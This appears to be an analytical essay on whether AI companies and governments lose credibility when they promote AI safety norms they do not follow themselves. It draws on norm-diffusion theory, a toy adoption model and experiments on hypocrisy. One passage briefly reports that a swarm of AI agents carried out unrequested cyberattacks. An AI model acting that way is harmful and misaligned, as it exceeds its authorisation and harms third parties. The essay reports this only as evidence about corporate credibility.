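# Whether leading AI states and companies can credibly promote safety norms they do not follow themselves

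## What counts as promoting a norm one does not follow

Several companies that build the most capable AI systems also campaign for limits on building them, and the governments of the United States and China have both signed a declaration on AI safety while competing to lead the field. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. Anthropic kept building its own models while it was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, as Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The day after the essay appeared, Global Times, a Chinese state-backed tabloid, described it as part of a "silent AI Cold War" that was "hypocritical and short-sighted", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global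 Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry instead complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

A charge of hypocrisy can mean that Amodei lacks standing, the moral entitlement to blame others or make demands of them. It can also mean that he lacks credibility, so nobody will believe him or do what he asks. Someone can lack standing and still be credible, because people sometimes follow advice from a person they think has no right to give it. For AI safety, the practical question is credibility, because most of the actors with enough influence to spread a safety norm are also building the technology.

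### Norms, promoters and audiences

A norm is a shared expectation about how a state or company ought to behave, whether or not it is law. *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change* (Bloomfield, 2015) uses a definition common in international relations: a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. "Frontier AI companies should test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it" is a norm in this sense because it concerns what a class of actors should do, which may differ from what they usually do.

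The promoter is the state or company that urges others to accept a norm. Scholars often write about "norm entrepreneurs", who try to change the prevailing rules to ones they think better. "Promoter" also covers a government that adopts a norm late or for its own advantage. The audience is the governments, companies or publics that the promoter wants to win over. Bloomfield criticises early research for treating audiences as passive followers. Audiences also argue back and promote norms of their own. China's foreign ministry, part of Amodei's audience in 2026, had already called in October 2023 for an international institution to govern AI, in a document that MIRI quotes in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

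Adoption means accepting a norm in words, law or policy, and compliance means acting on it. The United States and China both adopted a norm of safe AI development when they signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. Whether a laboratory in either country would hold back a dangerous model is a question of compliance. Adoption without compliance is common, and sociologists call it "decoupling". *Dilemmas of Global Governance*, a draft conference paper (Lipson 2006), gives the example of firms that set up affirmative action offices and go on hiring as before. A promoter's bad example might therefore lead fewer others to adopt the norm, or it might leave adoption unchanged but considerably reduce compliance.

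### Five kinds of inconsistency

A promoter's conduct can fall out of line with its message in at least five ways.

- Breach: the promoter breaks a rule that applies to it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and several missed the date.
- Exemption: the rule leaves some of the promoter's own conduct, often military, outside its scope. The European Union holds up its AI Act as a model for other countries, and the Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.
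- Non-membership: the promoter urges others to accept a rule or treaty that it has not accepted itself. A government would be in this position if it pressed others to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, and did not ratify it.
- Racing: the promoter builds ever stronger AI at competitive speed, which may break no rule but works against the purpose of the safety norms it promotes. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for a greater global effort on AI while, according to NPR's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026), China's five-year plan gave priority to progress at the frontier of the technology.
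- Retreat: the promoter openly withdraws or weakens a commitment it made earlier. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge, dating from 2018, not to build AI for weapons.

An audience needs different knowledge to detect each of these. Anyone can read an exemption in the text of a law, but a breach may stay hidden until an insider discloses it or an auditor finds it. Recognising racing requires a judgement about the norm's purpose, on which reasonable people will disagree. The kinds also overlap, because a company about to break its own pledge can weaken it first, turning what would have been a breach into a retreat.

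### What the word "hypocrisy" adds

All five kinds describe a gap between conduct and message, but calling that gap hypocrisy also makes a claim about sincerity. The political theorist Ruth Grant, in a passage that Lipson discusses, reserves the word for people who profess principles they have no intention of following. Grant regards falling short of principles one does hold as ordinary human weakness. Suzanne Dovi similarly distinguishes "vicious hypocrites" from "tragic compromisers", whose values conflict so that they have to violate one they really hold. Dovi's test for vicious hypocrisy has four parts: the act contradicts the stated value, the person could have acted otherwise, there is evidence of conscious deception, and the deceiver aims to profit at the expense of the deceived.

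The test is hard to apply. Dovi's main example is the American-led bombing campaign over Kosovo in 1999, which the United States justified by international norms but carried out without authorisation from the UN Security Council. Dovi considers this hypocrisy, while Lipson considers it a tragic compromise and takes their disagreement as a sign that nobody can identify hypocrisy objectively. The alternative is to study when audiences attribute hypocrisy and what happens when they do. This is the right approach for studying credibility, because an audience acts on what it believes about the promoter, and that belief may be wrong. Lipson cites research on an organisation whose leader sincerely held its values, but whose employees thought the leader a hypocrite because they understood those values differently.

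A further complication is that different parts of a state or company may have different aims. A foreign ministry may promote limits on military AI in good faith while the defence ministry buys the weapons. Organisation theorists use the term "organized hypocrisy" for a lasting gap between what an organisation says and what it does, produced by demands it cannot satisfy together. Nils Brunsson, who introduced the idea, argues that such a gap can open without anyone intending it, because separate departments answer to separate pressures. Stephen Krasner, who applied the idea to states, argues that rulers deliberately affirm a norm in public while doing what power requires. Outsiders often cannot tell whether the gap is deliberate.

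Critics also use the word for three things that need involve no insincerity at all.

One is a change of mind. Amodei writes that proposals to pause AI "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, and that the case for slowing down is now strong. Someone who argued against a pause in 2023 and for a slowdown in 2026 held different opinions at different times. This differs from retreat because an opinion is not a promise, and nobody had grounds to rely on it. A retreat can follow from an honest change of mind, but it still withdraws a commitment that others may have relied on. It becomes plainly inconsistent if the promoter keeps asking others to honor the commitment it has dropped.

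A company or state can also fail to follow a norm despite trying. In his September essay, Amodei points to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, and he concedes that similar though less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic. A company that tells others to keep their systems under control, and loses control of its own, may well have broken the norm, if the norm requires a result and not just an effort. But the failure does not show that the company never meant what it said. Better evidence of whether it did is what it had done to prevent the failure, and whether it reported the failure afterwards.

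The remaining case, and the one that matters most for AI, is the conditional commitment, a promise to accept a limit if others accept it too. In June 2026 two Anthropic staff members wrote in the company's *When AI builds itself* that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if systems existed for checking whether developers around the world had really slowed, and if the other developers at or near the frontier also verifiably slowed down. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has moved some way toward a similar position. Asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big companies were willing, he replied "I think so", as quoted in the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). By July he was calling for a US standards body and, if testing uncovered major risks, a coordinated slowdown, as Semafor reported in *DeepMind's Hassabis calls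 for AI government oversight*.

A company that promises to stop if others stop does not break its promise by continuing while they continue. Suppose a company would most like everyone to slow down, but would rather nobody did than slow down alone. It has reason both to keep building and to ask for a common slowdown, and the two are consistent. Many people in the industry describe their situation this way. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

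A company whose first choice is for its rivals to stop while it keeps building can also say "we will stop if you stop", and it gives up nothing by promising this as long as the condition looks unlikely to be met. Only conduct distinguishes such a company from a sincere one, specifically whether it spells out the trigger, accepts outside checking, and works to bring the condition about or to prevent it. In the forum thread *When AI builds itself Anthropic Institute linkpost*, one commenter found Anthropic's position "pretty defensible", and another asked what the company could do now, on its own, to bind itself. Even sincere conditional promises will lead to no action if each side waits for the other to go first. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster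 said the United States must prove its AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any substantive talks.

### Two hard cases

A company can ask for a rule that would bind everyone while doing what the rule would forbid. Anthropic comes close to this. In June 2026 Amodei called for binding regulation of frontier models along the lines of aviation safety, and the company released a new model, Claude Fable 5, the same week, as The Decoder noted in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people. Anthropic had already reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May. The company says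 it has not reached full recursive self-improvement, so its present conduct may fall within the limits it proposes. Even if it did not, Anthropic would be in the same position as a rich person who votes for higher taxes but pays only what current law requires. There would be no breach, because the rule does not exist yet, and no exemption, because the rule would bind the company along with everyone else. Nor is there a treaty that it has declined to join.

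The remaining case is racing, and how badly it contradicts the message depends on how much the company would achieve by stopping alone. Anthropic says that a lone pause would change who leads and do little else. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whose post Willison (2026) republished, thinks there is an easy remedy, which is for the laboratory with the best model to agree not to use it for frontier research and to give everyone else access to it. Then, he says, "by definition" the frontier does not advance. But it still could, because a rival could use the same model to overtake the leader. Howard's proposal nevertheless raises the central question of whether restraint by the leader alone would slow the field. If it would, a leader that wants the field to slow and does not hold back is acting against its own stated aim. Amodei grants part of this, writing that being ahead "also accelerates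 the field", and argues that a leading company is also better placed to pull others towards safer practices.

The other hard case is a treaty that openly gives its members different duties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five members keep nuclear weapons and bars the rest from acquiring them. When one of the five urges others to abstain, it breaks no rule by keeping its arsenal, because the other members accepted that exemption when they joined. Yet Article VI of the same treaty obliges members to pursue negotiations on disarmament, and critics accuse the nuclear powers of ignoring it. Keeping the arsenal indefinitely looks like a breach of that article. Because two rules apply to the same conduct, anyone who accuses a nuclear power of inconsistency has to say which rule they mean. The same would hold for an AI treaty that let today's leaders keep systems it denied to everyone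 else.

### The argument that inconsistent promotion fails

Those who think a state or company must follow a safety norm before promoting it rely on an argument with four premises, usually without saying so.

1. The audience notices the inconsistency and counts it as one.
2. It therefore thinks less of the promoter's sincerity or of the norm.
3. That makes it less likely to adopt the norm or comply with it.
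4. Nothing else makes up the loss.

Therefore inconsistent promotion fails.

A hypocrisy cost is the support, trust or cooperation that a promoter loses because its conduct contradicts its message. Here, a promoter fails if the norm gets less adoption or compliance than it needs to work. A promoter can incur a hypocrisy cost and still succeed.

Evidence on whether audiences notice the inconsistency comes from what officials, journalists and ordinary people say without prompting. Experiments are less useful here, because the experimenter normally tells participants about the inconsistency. The evidence also has to come from the audience that matters. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the technology commentator Xiang Ligang spelled out a contradiction between seeking China's cooperation and trying to widen the American lead, but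 a comment in a state newspaper does not show that a government deciding what to sign would notice it too.

Experiments are the best source on how a promoter's failure to follow a norm affects opinion. Researchers can show similar groups the same appeal, vary only whether the promoter follows the norm, and compare the answers. They need to measure opinion of the promoter separately from opinion of the norm. For example, the sceptics in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* read the company's warnings as business strategy. That is a judgement about Anthropic's motives, and someone who shares it can still want AI companies regulated.

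Showing that a promoter's hypocrisy affects what audiences do, and not only what they think, requires records of behaviour, such as signatures, votes, laws and company policies. It also requires some way to tell whether hypocrisy is an audience's real reason for refusing or an excuse, since a government that never meant to cooperate gains by citing it. Some audiences also refuse without complaining of hypocrisy. President Trump, for example, dismissed the calls for a slowdown in September 2026 on the ground that "whoever wins AI, wins". The useful comparisons are between similar audiences facing promoters with different records, or between one audience's responses before and after a promoter's conduct changed.

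Power, payment, reliable verification or the audience's own interest in the norm might each outweigh a bad example, and historical case studies can show whether they did. Bloomfield found that most early studies of norms looked at norms that spread. A study limited to those will always find that the bad example was outweighed, so the cases should also include norms that failed to spread.

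## How norms spread, and where the promoter's own conduct enters

How much a promoter's bad example hinders the spread of a norm depends on why the audience would otherwise have accepted it. A government that signs a treaty to keep its foreign aid will probably sign regardless of how the donor behaves at home, but one that signs because it admires the donor may well care about that behavior. Research on how norms spread identifies several reasons for accepting them, and the promoter's conduct matters far more for some than for others.

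### The life cycle of a norm

The most influential account, *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), describes a "life cycle" with three stages. In the first, emergence, campaigners try to persuade a critical mass of states to accept a norm. Many norms never reach this tipping point. If one does, it enters the second stage, a cascade, in which early adopters, campaigners and international organisations press the remaining states to join. Many do so without domestic pressure, because their leaders want legitimacy, to fit in with their peers, or to think well of themselves. In the third stage, internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm and follow it out of habit.

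A norm can spread from countries that do not yet follow it, as votes for women did. The campaign dates from the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848, and it took until 1930 for twenty countries, about a third of those that then existed, to let women vote. Some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Several of the founding campaigners were American or British, but New Zealand, Australia and Finland acted first, and the United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later. The campaigners were consistent, though, since they were demanding the vote from their own governments too.

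Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively suggest that tipping rarely happens before a third of all states have adopted a norm, and they add that some states count for more than others. A state is "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state's support. France and Britain both produced landmines, so their decision to back a ban in 1997 mattered more than the same decision by a country that had none. Moral stature can also make a state critical, as it did for South Africa under Nelson Mandela. A norm can cascade without the support of every critical state, as the landmine norm did even though the United States refused to join the treaty.

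The United States and China are critical to norms about frontier AI because the companies that build the strongest models are there. A third of the world's governments could adopt a rule on testing such models without covering a single frontier developer. If either the United States or China promotes the rule but does not comply, it loses credibility and leaves much of the conduct the rule is meant to govern uncovered.

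A promoter's conduct probably matters most while a norm is emerging, when the audience has little else to judge the norm by. Once dozens of states have joined, a hesitant government faces pressure from all of them, and one member's bad record matters less. AI safety norms are still emerging, and they have weakened. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) recounts that the 2023 Bletchley Park summit launched safety institutes on several continents. Within two years Britain and the United States had renamed theirs, and the 2025 summit had replaced "AI Safety" with "AI Action" in its name.

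A norm can still have force when a state breaks it. Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of norms in how states justify their actions, separately from the actions themselves. When the United States explained why it had to keep using landmines in South Korea, it acknowledged the norm against them, because without that norm it would have had nothing to explain. A promoter that breaks a safety norm therefore harms the norm less if it offers a justification than if it sees no need for one.

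### Resistance and local adaptation

The norm life cycle model mostly describes people who want change. In *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, Bloomfield adds their opponents, the "antipreneurs" who defend the existing order. They can try to stop a new norm by denying that there is a problem and, if that fails, by attacking the proposed solution as untried. They have an advantage because most people prefer the status quo until it fails badly. Even then, the old rule tends to survive unless a credible replacement with social support is ready.

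Voting rules often help opponents of a change as well. The International Whaling Commission can change its quotas only with a three-quarters majority. Opponents of whaling reached that majority by bringing in new members, which raised the total from 17 in 1979 to 39 in 1982, and the commission then cut the commercial quota to zero. The same rule later protected the ban against Japan, which recruited members of its own but never came near three-quarters, and left the commission in 2019. Opponents who can block a change this way do not need to point out the promoter's hypocrisy, and if they do complain of it, removing the inconsistency may not change the outcome.

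Opponents who lack a veto have to persuade others, and they can use the promoter's conduct to do so. Bloomfield cites Andrew Payne's study of a campaign for global labour standards that failed largely because governments and groups in developing countries described it as a new form of protectionism. By alleging a selfish motive, they could oppose the campaign without defending poor working conditions. The Chinese commentators who called Anthropic's proposals commercially driven also alleged a selfish motive.

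A charge of hypocrisy can even help a norm, because it takes for granted that the norm is a good one. Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann, whose work Bloomfield discusses, found that disputes over how to apply a norm typically strengthen it, while disputes over whether it is valid weaken it. Bloomfield doubts that this holds for new norms. A new norm grows stronger as precedents accumulate, so an opponent who prevents anyone from applying it can keep it weak without questioning its validity. By the same reasoning, a promoter that exempts itself from a new norm deprives it of a precedent it needed. That loss matters more for AI safety norms, which have hardly any precedents, than for an old norm such as the ban on wartime plunder, which can survive many exceptions.

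Audiences also change norms to suit themselves, which Amitav Acharya calls localisation in *How Ideas Spread* (2004). Local actors select the parts of a foreign norm that fit their existing beliefs, discard the rest, and often use the result to strengthen institutions they already had. Acharya compared two proposals made to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in the 1990s. One drew on European ideas of common security, and ASEAN adapted it into a new forum for security talks across the Asia-Pacific. The other would have loosened the rule against interfering in other members' internal affairs, and it produced only weak policy instruments. Acharya attributes the difference to how well each idea could be fitted to what ASEAN already valued. The security forum did not require members to weaken the non-interference rule, which was part of the group's identity.

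Localisation gives a norm some distance from its original promoter. "Insider proponents" argue for it, and the audience judges them by their local standing. In the Soviet Union, for example, supporters of a purely defensive military posture revived a defensive "tradition" from Soviet history so that they would not seem to be borrowing from the West. But Acharya also sets the condition that the audience must not see insider proponents as "stooges" of outsiders. A foreign promoter with a bad record could therefore still do damage by embarrassing its local allies. A Chinese scientist who argues for limits on AI from Chinese law and Chinese accidents is less exposed to this risk than one who quotes an American company.

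### Six routes from promoter to audience

Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction: The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, group the ways one country's policy can affect another's into coercion, competition, learning and emulation. They test these against the possibility that each government decides independently. A country might, for example, regulate AI because of an accident in its own hospitals, without being influenced by anyone promoting a norm. Where a promoter does have influence, it can work in at least six ways.

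Persuasion works by giving reasons. The promoter's conduct doesn't change whether an argument is sound, but it matters whenever the audience cannot check the argument. A company that warns about its next model knows things about the model that outsiders do not. If it keeps building the model, outsiders may conclude that the danger is smaller than the company claims. Survey experiments can measure how strongly people draw that conclusion. A promoter can reduce the problem by publishing evidence that others can test.

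Promoters of a norm are also more persuasive when they seem to have nothing to gain from it. Bloomfield takes an example from work by Wayne Sandholtz. In 1815, the powers that had defeated Napoleon disagreed over whether to plunder France in return for what it had looted. Britain argued against it and prevailed. Britain looked disinterested because Napoleon had never conquered it, so it had no looted treasures to avenge. But Britain also had great diplomatic power, so it is unclear from this case how much looking disinterested helped.

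Pressure and reward work by changing what the audience gains or loses. A government that needs a loan from the International Monetary Fund has a reason to meet the Fund's conditions whether or not the Fund's richest members would meet them at home. The promoter's conduct hardly matters for adoption as long as the promoter can deliver the reward or carry out the threat. It can matter indirectly if the promoter needs allies to join in the pressure and they object to its record. The greater drawback is expense. Simmons and colleagues note that the more a weaker party resists, the more the stronger one must spend on incentives, monitoring and enforcement.

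The promoter's conduct is central when norms spread by imitation, or emulation. Governments copy countries they regard as successful or similar to themselves, often without knowing whether the policy works. *The Globalization of Liberalization*, a study of how countries opened their economies to foreign trade and capital, found that governments followed the policies of their sociocultural peers as well as their economic competitors. Governments considering an AI safety norm may therefore follow the example of a peer country rather than that of the United States or China.

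Those who adopt a norm may also copy its promoter's failure to follow it. Simmons and colleagues report a study by David Strang and Patricia Chang, which found that many countries ratified treaties on welfare rights, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. The poorer countries lacked the money, so they did not necessarily act in bad faith. Still, the study shows that many countries can formally adopt a norm without changing their conduct. If a promoter signs a safety declaration and then races to develop AI, its imitators can easily do the same without rejecting the norm.

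Norms spread through learning when a policy does well in one country and others come to expect more benefit from adopting it. A promoter that does not follow its own norm produces no results to learn from, so other adopters have to supply them. Following the norm can also discourage others. Suppose a leading AI company delays a model for six months of extra testing, finds nothing and loses its customers to a rival. The company did what it promoted, but others would learn that testing is expensive. Governments also weigh evidence unevenly. In a study of rich countries by Chang Kil Lee and David Strang, governments responded to evidence that a smaller public sector helped the economy and gave much less weight to evidence that a larger one did. An audience that already wants to build AI quickly may likewise give more weight to evidence against safety rules than to evidence for them.

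A promoter's failure to comply does the most direct harm when norms spread through reciprocity, because the promoter's restraint is part of what others hope to get in return for their own. Simmons and colleagues describe how this works in economic regulation: several countries can keep strict rules as long as their competitors do too, but once one relaxes its rules and starts to attract investment, the others have strong incentives to follow, whatever its reasons. Similarly, an AI company that wants everyone to slow down but keeps building because nobody else has slowed puts the same competitive pressure on its rivals as one that calls for a slowdown insincerely.

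Who promotes a norm therefore matters. A small country with no AI industry can comply perfectly, but its compliance gives the United States or China nothing of value, because each wants restraint from the other. An audience that can check a rival's conduct, and drop the norm in time if the rival cheats, can adopt it with less trust.

Market rules bind outsiders who want to sell in that market. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI systems on the European market, and they must comply whatever they think of Europe's motives. The Basel Accord is an older example from banking. The leading financial powers adopted its rules on bank capital, and weaker countries then had to treat them as the standard. Simmons and colleagues also use Lloyd Gruber's phrase "go-it-alone power" for cases where large countries change the situation so much that others have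 little choice but to follow, as Mexico did when it liberalised after the United States and Canada had agreed on free trade.

Foreign companies follow a market rule because they want access to the market, so a promoter can exempt its own army and still bind them. If it also exempted its own companies, it would again face charges of protectionism, and other governments might retaliate. The main weakness of this route for AI safety is that a rule about products on sale does not cover a model that a laboratory uses only internally or one that an army builds for itself, and some of the most dangerous uses may be of these kinds.

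Norms can spread by several routes at once. Zachary Elkins, Andrew Guzman and Beth Simmons studied treaties that protect foreign investors and found that developing countries were much more likely to sign when their closest competitors had signed. They also found some evidence of learning and could not rule out coercion, but saw no sign that countries copied others that shared their region, language or colonial history. A promoter's hypocrisy might have offended some of these governments without changing what they signed.

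### Norms made by practice

All six routes start from a norm that somebody has stated. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, Bode and Huelss (2018) argue that norms also arise from what organisations do. They distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is morally right, from procedural norms, which concern what works within an organisation, such as speed or efficiency in an army. Armed forces adopt a technique because it gives them an advantage, it becomes routine, and other forces adopt it to keep up. Over time, the useful technique comes to seem acceptable, and its use changes what people think the fundamental norm requires.

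Their main example is the American use of armed drones against suspected terrorists, which set precedents for killing outside conventional battlefields that other states can now use. In an earlier article, Bode and Huelss (2017) point to the unrestricted submarine warfare of the Second World War, which undermined rules that states had already agreed on. This process often draws little attention. Bode (2023), in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, argues that the design and operation of existing weapons, and the training of the people who use them, have already shaped what states mean by human control. In Ruigrok (2026), *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode gives the example of an air defence operator who may have as little as ten seconds to approve a target. A government can promote human control at the United Nations while its own air defence crews are establishing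 in practice that ten seconds is enough time to exercise it.

Smaller powers also set such precedents. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that smaller wars serve as testing grounds for autonomous weapons and AI-generated disinformation, and that practices that become normal in them weaken the limits on great powers too.

If this is right, a promoter that does not follow its own norm spreads two norms, one through what it says and another through what it does. Its audience can accept the message and still follow the example, by signing the declaration and also buying the drones. Counting signatures would therefore make the promotion look more successful than it was.

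This theory is not the only explanation for copying. A state may buy drones because they work, without considering whether America has made them acceptable, in which case competition or learning explains the purchase. A related problem is that a norm cannot explain behaviour if the behaviour is the only evidence for the norm, which is why Finnemore and Sikkink separate the two. Bode and Huelss accept that drone strikes have not created customary law, which requires states to believe that the law demands or permits a practice. Their article proposes a research programme and does not measure how much of the copying is due to precedent. A state citing another's conduct to justify its own would be better evidence. But under either explanation, a promoter that does not practise the restraint it wants from others gives them a reason not to practise it.

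### A simple model of adoption

A small model shows when the promoter's conduct decides the outcome. It is an original illustration with invented numbers, and it does not come from any of the studies above. A government is considering a norm that another state promotes. It adopts the norm if

b + m + p·g ≥ c

where

- b is the benefit it gets from following the norm whatever others do;
- m is any reward it receives, or penalty it avoids, by adopting;
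- g is the further gain if the promoter also complies, including the ground it does not lose to the promoter;
- p is the probability, in the government's own estimate, that the promoter will comply;
- c is the cost of following the norm.

Let c = 13, b = 4, m = 1 and g = 20. Without the promoter's compliance, the norm is worth 5 to the government, 8 less than its cost. The expected gain from reciprocity covers that gap if p is at least 8/20, or 0.40. If the government thinks the promoter is as likely to comply as not, p is 0.50 and the government adopts the norm.

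Now the promoter asks for an exemption for its own military laboratories. The government believes that a promoter that will not comply is three times as likely to ask for this as one that will. Suppose that, of 100 promoters, 50 will comply and 50 will not. If 10 of the compliers ask for the exemption, 30 of the others do. Only 10 of the 40 that ask will comply, so p falls to 0.25. This is below 0.40, so the government refuses.

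The promoter could win the government back with money or market access. Raising m from 1 to 5 lowers the necessary p to 4/20, or 0.20, and the government adopts the norm even though it still distrusts the promoter. A costly signal, an act whose cost would deter an insincere promoter, would instead raise p. If the norm is worth its cost to the government on its own, as when b = 13, p is irrelevant.

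| Situation | b | m | p·g | Total (13 needed) | Adopts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | 4 | 1 | 0.50 × 20 = 10 | 15 | Yes |
| Exemption | 4 | 1 | 0.25 × 20 = 5 | 10 | No |
| Exemption, larger reward | 4 | 5 | 0.25 × 20 = 5 | 14 | Yes |
| Exemption, norm worth its cost alone | 13 | 1 | 0.25 × 20 = 5 | 19 | Yes |

The exemption lowers the norm's value to this government by 5 units, which is the fall in p multiplied by g. If g were 4, the same fall in trust would lower it by 1. In this model, inconsistency therefore does the most harm where the norm's value depends on reciprocity. A country that makes suppliers test medical software protects its own patients whatever its neighbours do, so b is large and a hypocritical promoter can do little harm. A country that limits how powerful its AI companies' models may become gives up models that a rival may still build. Most of the norm's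 value then lies in g, and the promoter's conduct can determine whether the country adopts it.

Even then, with the original numbers, the exemption changes the outcome only if the government's initial p was at least 0.40 and below about 0.67. A government that began lower would have refused anyway, whatever it now says about the exemption. One that began higher trusts the promoter enough to adopt the norm despite the exemption. The same exemption can therefore lead a wary rival to refuse while a close ally still adopts.

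The model treats b as fixed, but the promoter's conduct can change the audience's estimate of it. When a company that understands AI better than its audience warns of a danger but carries on anyway, the audience may lower its estimate of the danger, and so of b. For example, when b = 13, m = 1 and g = 0, the audience gains nothing from the promoter's compliance, but the norm still fails if the promoter's conduct persuades the audience that b is below 12. Inconsistency can therefore damage a norm that does not depend on reciprocity, but only if the audience has no better source of information about the danger than the promoter.

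Rewards also have a limit that the inequality leaves out, because it describes only adoption. A government that adopts a norm mainly for m has a reason to sign, collect the reward and change nothing. To get compliance as well, the promoter has to tie the reward to conduct that somebody can check, and keep providing it.

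## What audiences infer from inconsistency: the experiments

When people learn that a promoter does not follow its own norm, they can conclude that the promoter is insincere, that the norm is not worth following, or both. Psychologists and political scientists have tested which conclusions people draw, mostly with short invented stories. Participants reliably thought less of the promoter. They seem to have thought much less of what the promoter recommended only when they were relying on the promoter to tell them whether it was worthwhile.

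### Whataboutism

In May 2021 Belarus forced a Ryanair flight to land in Minsk and arrested a dissident on board. When the United States condemned this, Russia's foreign ministry replied that the American government had forced down the Bolivian president's plane in 2013 while looking for Edward Snowden, who had leaked American intelligence secrets. Such a reply, which answers criticism by pointing to similar conduct by the critic, is called whataboutism. In *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes*, Chow and Levin (2024) tested how it affects American opinion.

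In August and September 2021, Chow and Levin showed 2,452 American adults two stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign government secretly gives $60 million to a candidate in a French presidential election. In the other, a foreign government keeps refugees in overcrowded, violent detention centres and plans to deport them. In both, the United States condemns the conduct and threatens punishment. Chow and Levin varied which country was at fault (Russia, Turkey or Germany) and whether it declined to comment, denied the charge or accused the United States of a double standard. Countries that made this accusation cited an American misdeed that was recent and similar, similar but decades old, or unrelated (the torture of terrorism suspects). The story included confirmation of the misdeed by independent fact-checkers.

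Respondents then said whether they approved of the American government's behaviour and whether they would support economic sanctions. The table shows how many percentage points lower approval and support were than among respondents who read that the accused country had no comment.

| Misdeed cited in the reply | Approval of US behaviour | Support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar and recent | −18 | −10 |
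| Similar but old | −13 | −9 |
| Unrelated | −7 | No clear change |

These are large effects for a single paragraph of text, but about half of the respondents still backed sanctions after the most damaging reply, down from nearly 60%. The effect on sanctions also varied by target country, according to Chow and Levin's *Appendix of Diplomacy of Whataboutism and U.S. Foreign Policy Attitudes*. In the election story, support for sanctions on Russia fell from 72% to 55%. Support for sanctions on Germany fell from 46% to 41%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

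Approval fell by 21 points when Russia made the charge and by 22 when Germany did, although Chow and Levin had expected it to do more damage coming from a friendly country. They argue that whataboutism works by giving people information about their own country, so the source matters little. The experiment's design probably contributed to the similar results, because fact-checkers vouched for every charge. Outside an experiment, a Russian accusation comes without that endorsement, and many Americans would dismiss it as false.

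In January 2022, Chow and Levin ran a second experiment with 3,200 adults, in which the State Department replied to the charge. In the election story, no reply had a detectable effect, whether the department dismissed the charge, claimed to have reformed, or argued that American interference had protected democracy. In the refugee story, two replies helped. Citing the number of refugees America had taken in reduced the loss of approval by 8 points, and admitting the problem while describing improvements reduced it by 11.

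Chow and Levin also used the first experiment to estimate why approval fell. They attribute about 32% of the fall to doubt that the American criticism reflected a genuine commitment, 12% to doubt that the United States was the right country to police such conduct, and 5% to seeing the two countries as moral equals. The second reason is closer to a complaint about standing. These shares are rough because the researchers assigned the stories at random but could not assign people's beliefs.

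Most of the explained loss therefore concerned the critic. Chow and Levin also suggested that Americans might come to see election meddling as more acceptable, to avoid thinking badly of their own country, but did not ask about this directly. Some written answers suggest the opposite. One respondent objected to telling another country to stop doing something that America also does, and added "Lead by example," which is a call for more compliance with the norm.

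The respondents came from the country promoting the norm, and the experiment did not measure whether the accused country changed its behaviour. The findings therefore apply most clearly to enforcement. A government that wanted to penalise a foreign AI developer for ignoring a safety rule could expect to lose support at home if its own companies had recently ignored the same rule.

In the experiment's preliminary survey, 53% of respondents considered American election interference in the past decade still relevant, 35% said the same of interference in the 2000s, and no more than 22% did for any earlier decade. A foreign government would therefore probably gain more by pointing to what American AI laboratories are doing now than by recalling Snowden's disclosures. People also had to notice the charge. A reply citing a similar and recent misdeed cut approval from 60% to 35% among attentive respondents,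 but only from 48% to 45% among inattentive ones. Inattentive people give noisier answers to everything, so this comparison probably exaggerates how much noticing matters.

### Hypocrisy as a false signal

Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) argue in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* that people who condemn bad conduct signal that they behave well themselves, and that listeners resent having been misled when the signal turns out to be false. This would explain why people dislike a hypocrite more than someone who does the same thing and says nothing, even though the hypocrite at least endorses the right standard.

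The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes five online studies that tested the theory. In the first, 619 participants read about everyday wrongdoing, such as a runner taking banned drugs or a student cheating in a chemistry exam. Characters who condemned the wrongdoing made a better impression only when participants had no information about how those characters behaved. In the second study, condemning the act improved a character's reputation more than directly claiming not to do it. In the third, participants thought worse of a character who condemned downloading music illegally and then did it than of one who did it and lied about it, though the difference was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. They rated the liars more than half a standard deviation below people who had done the same thing and said nothing.

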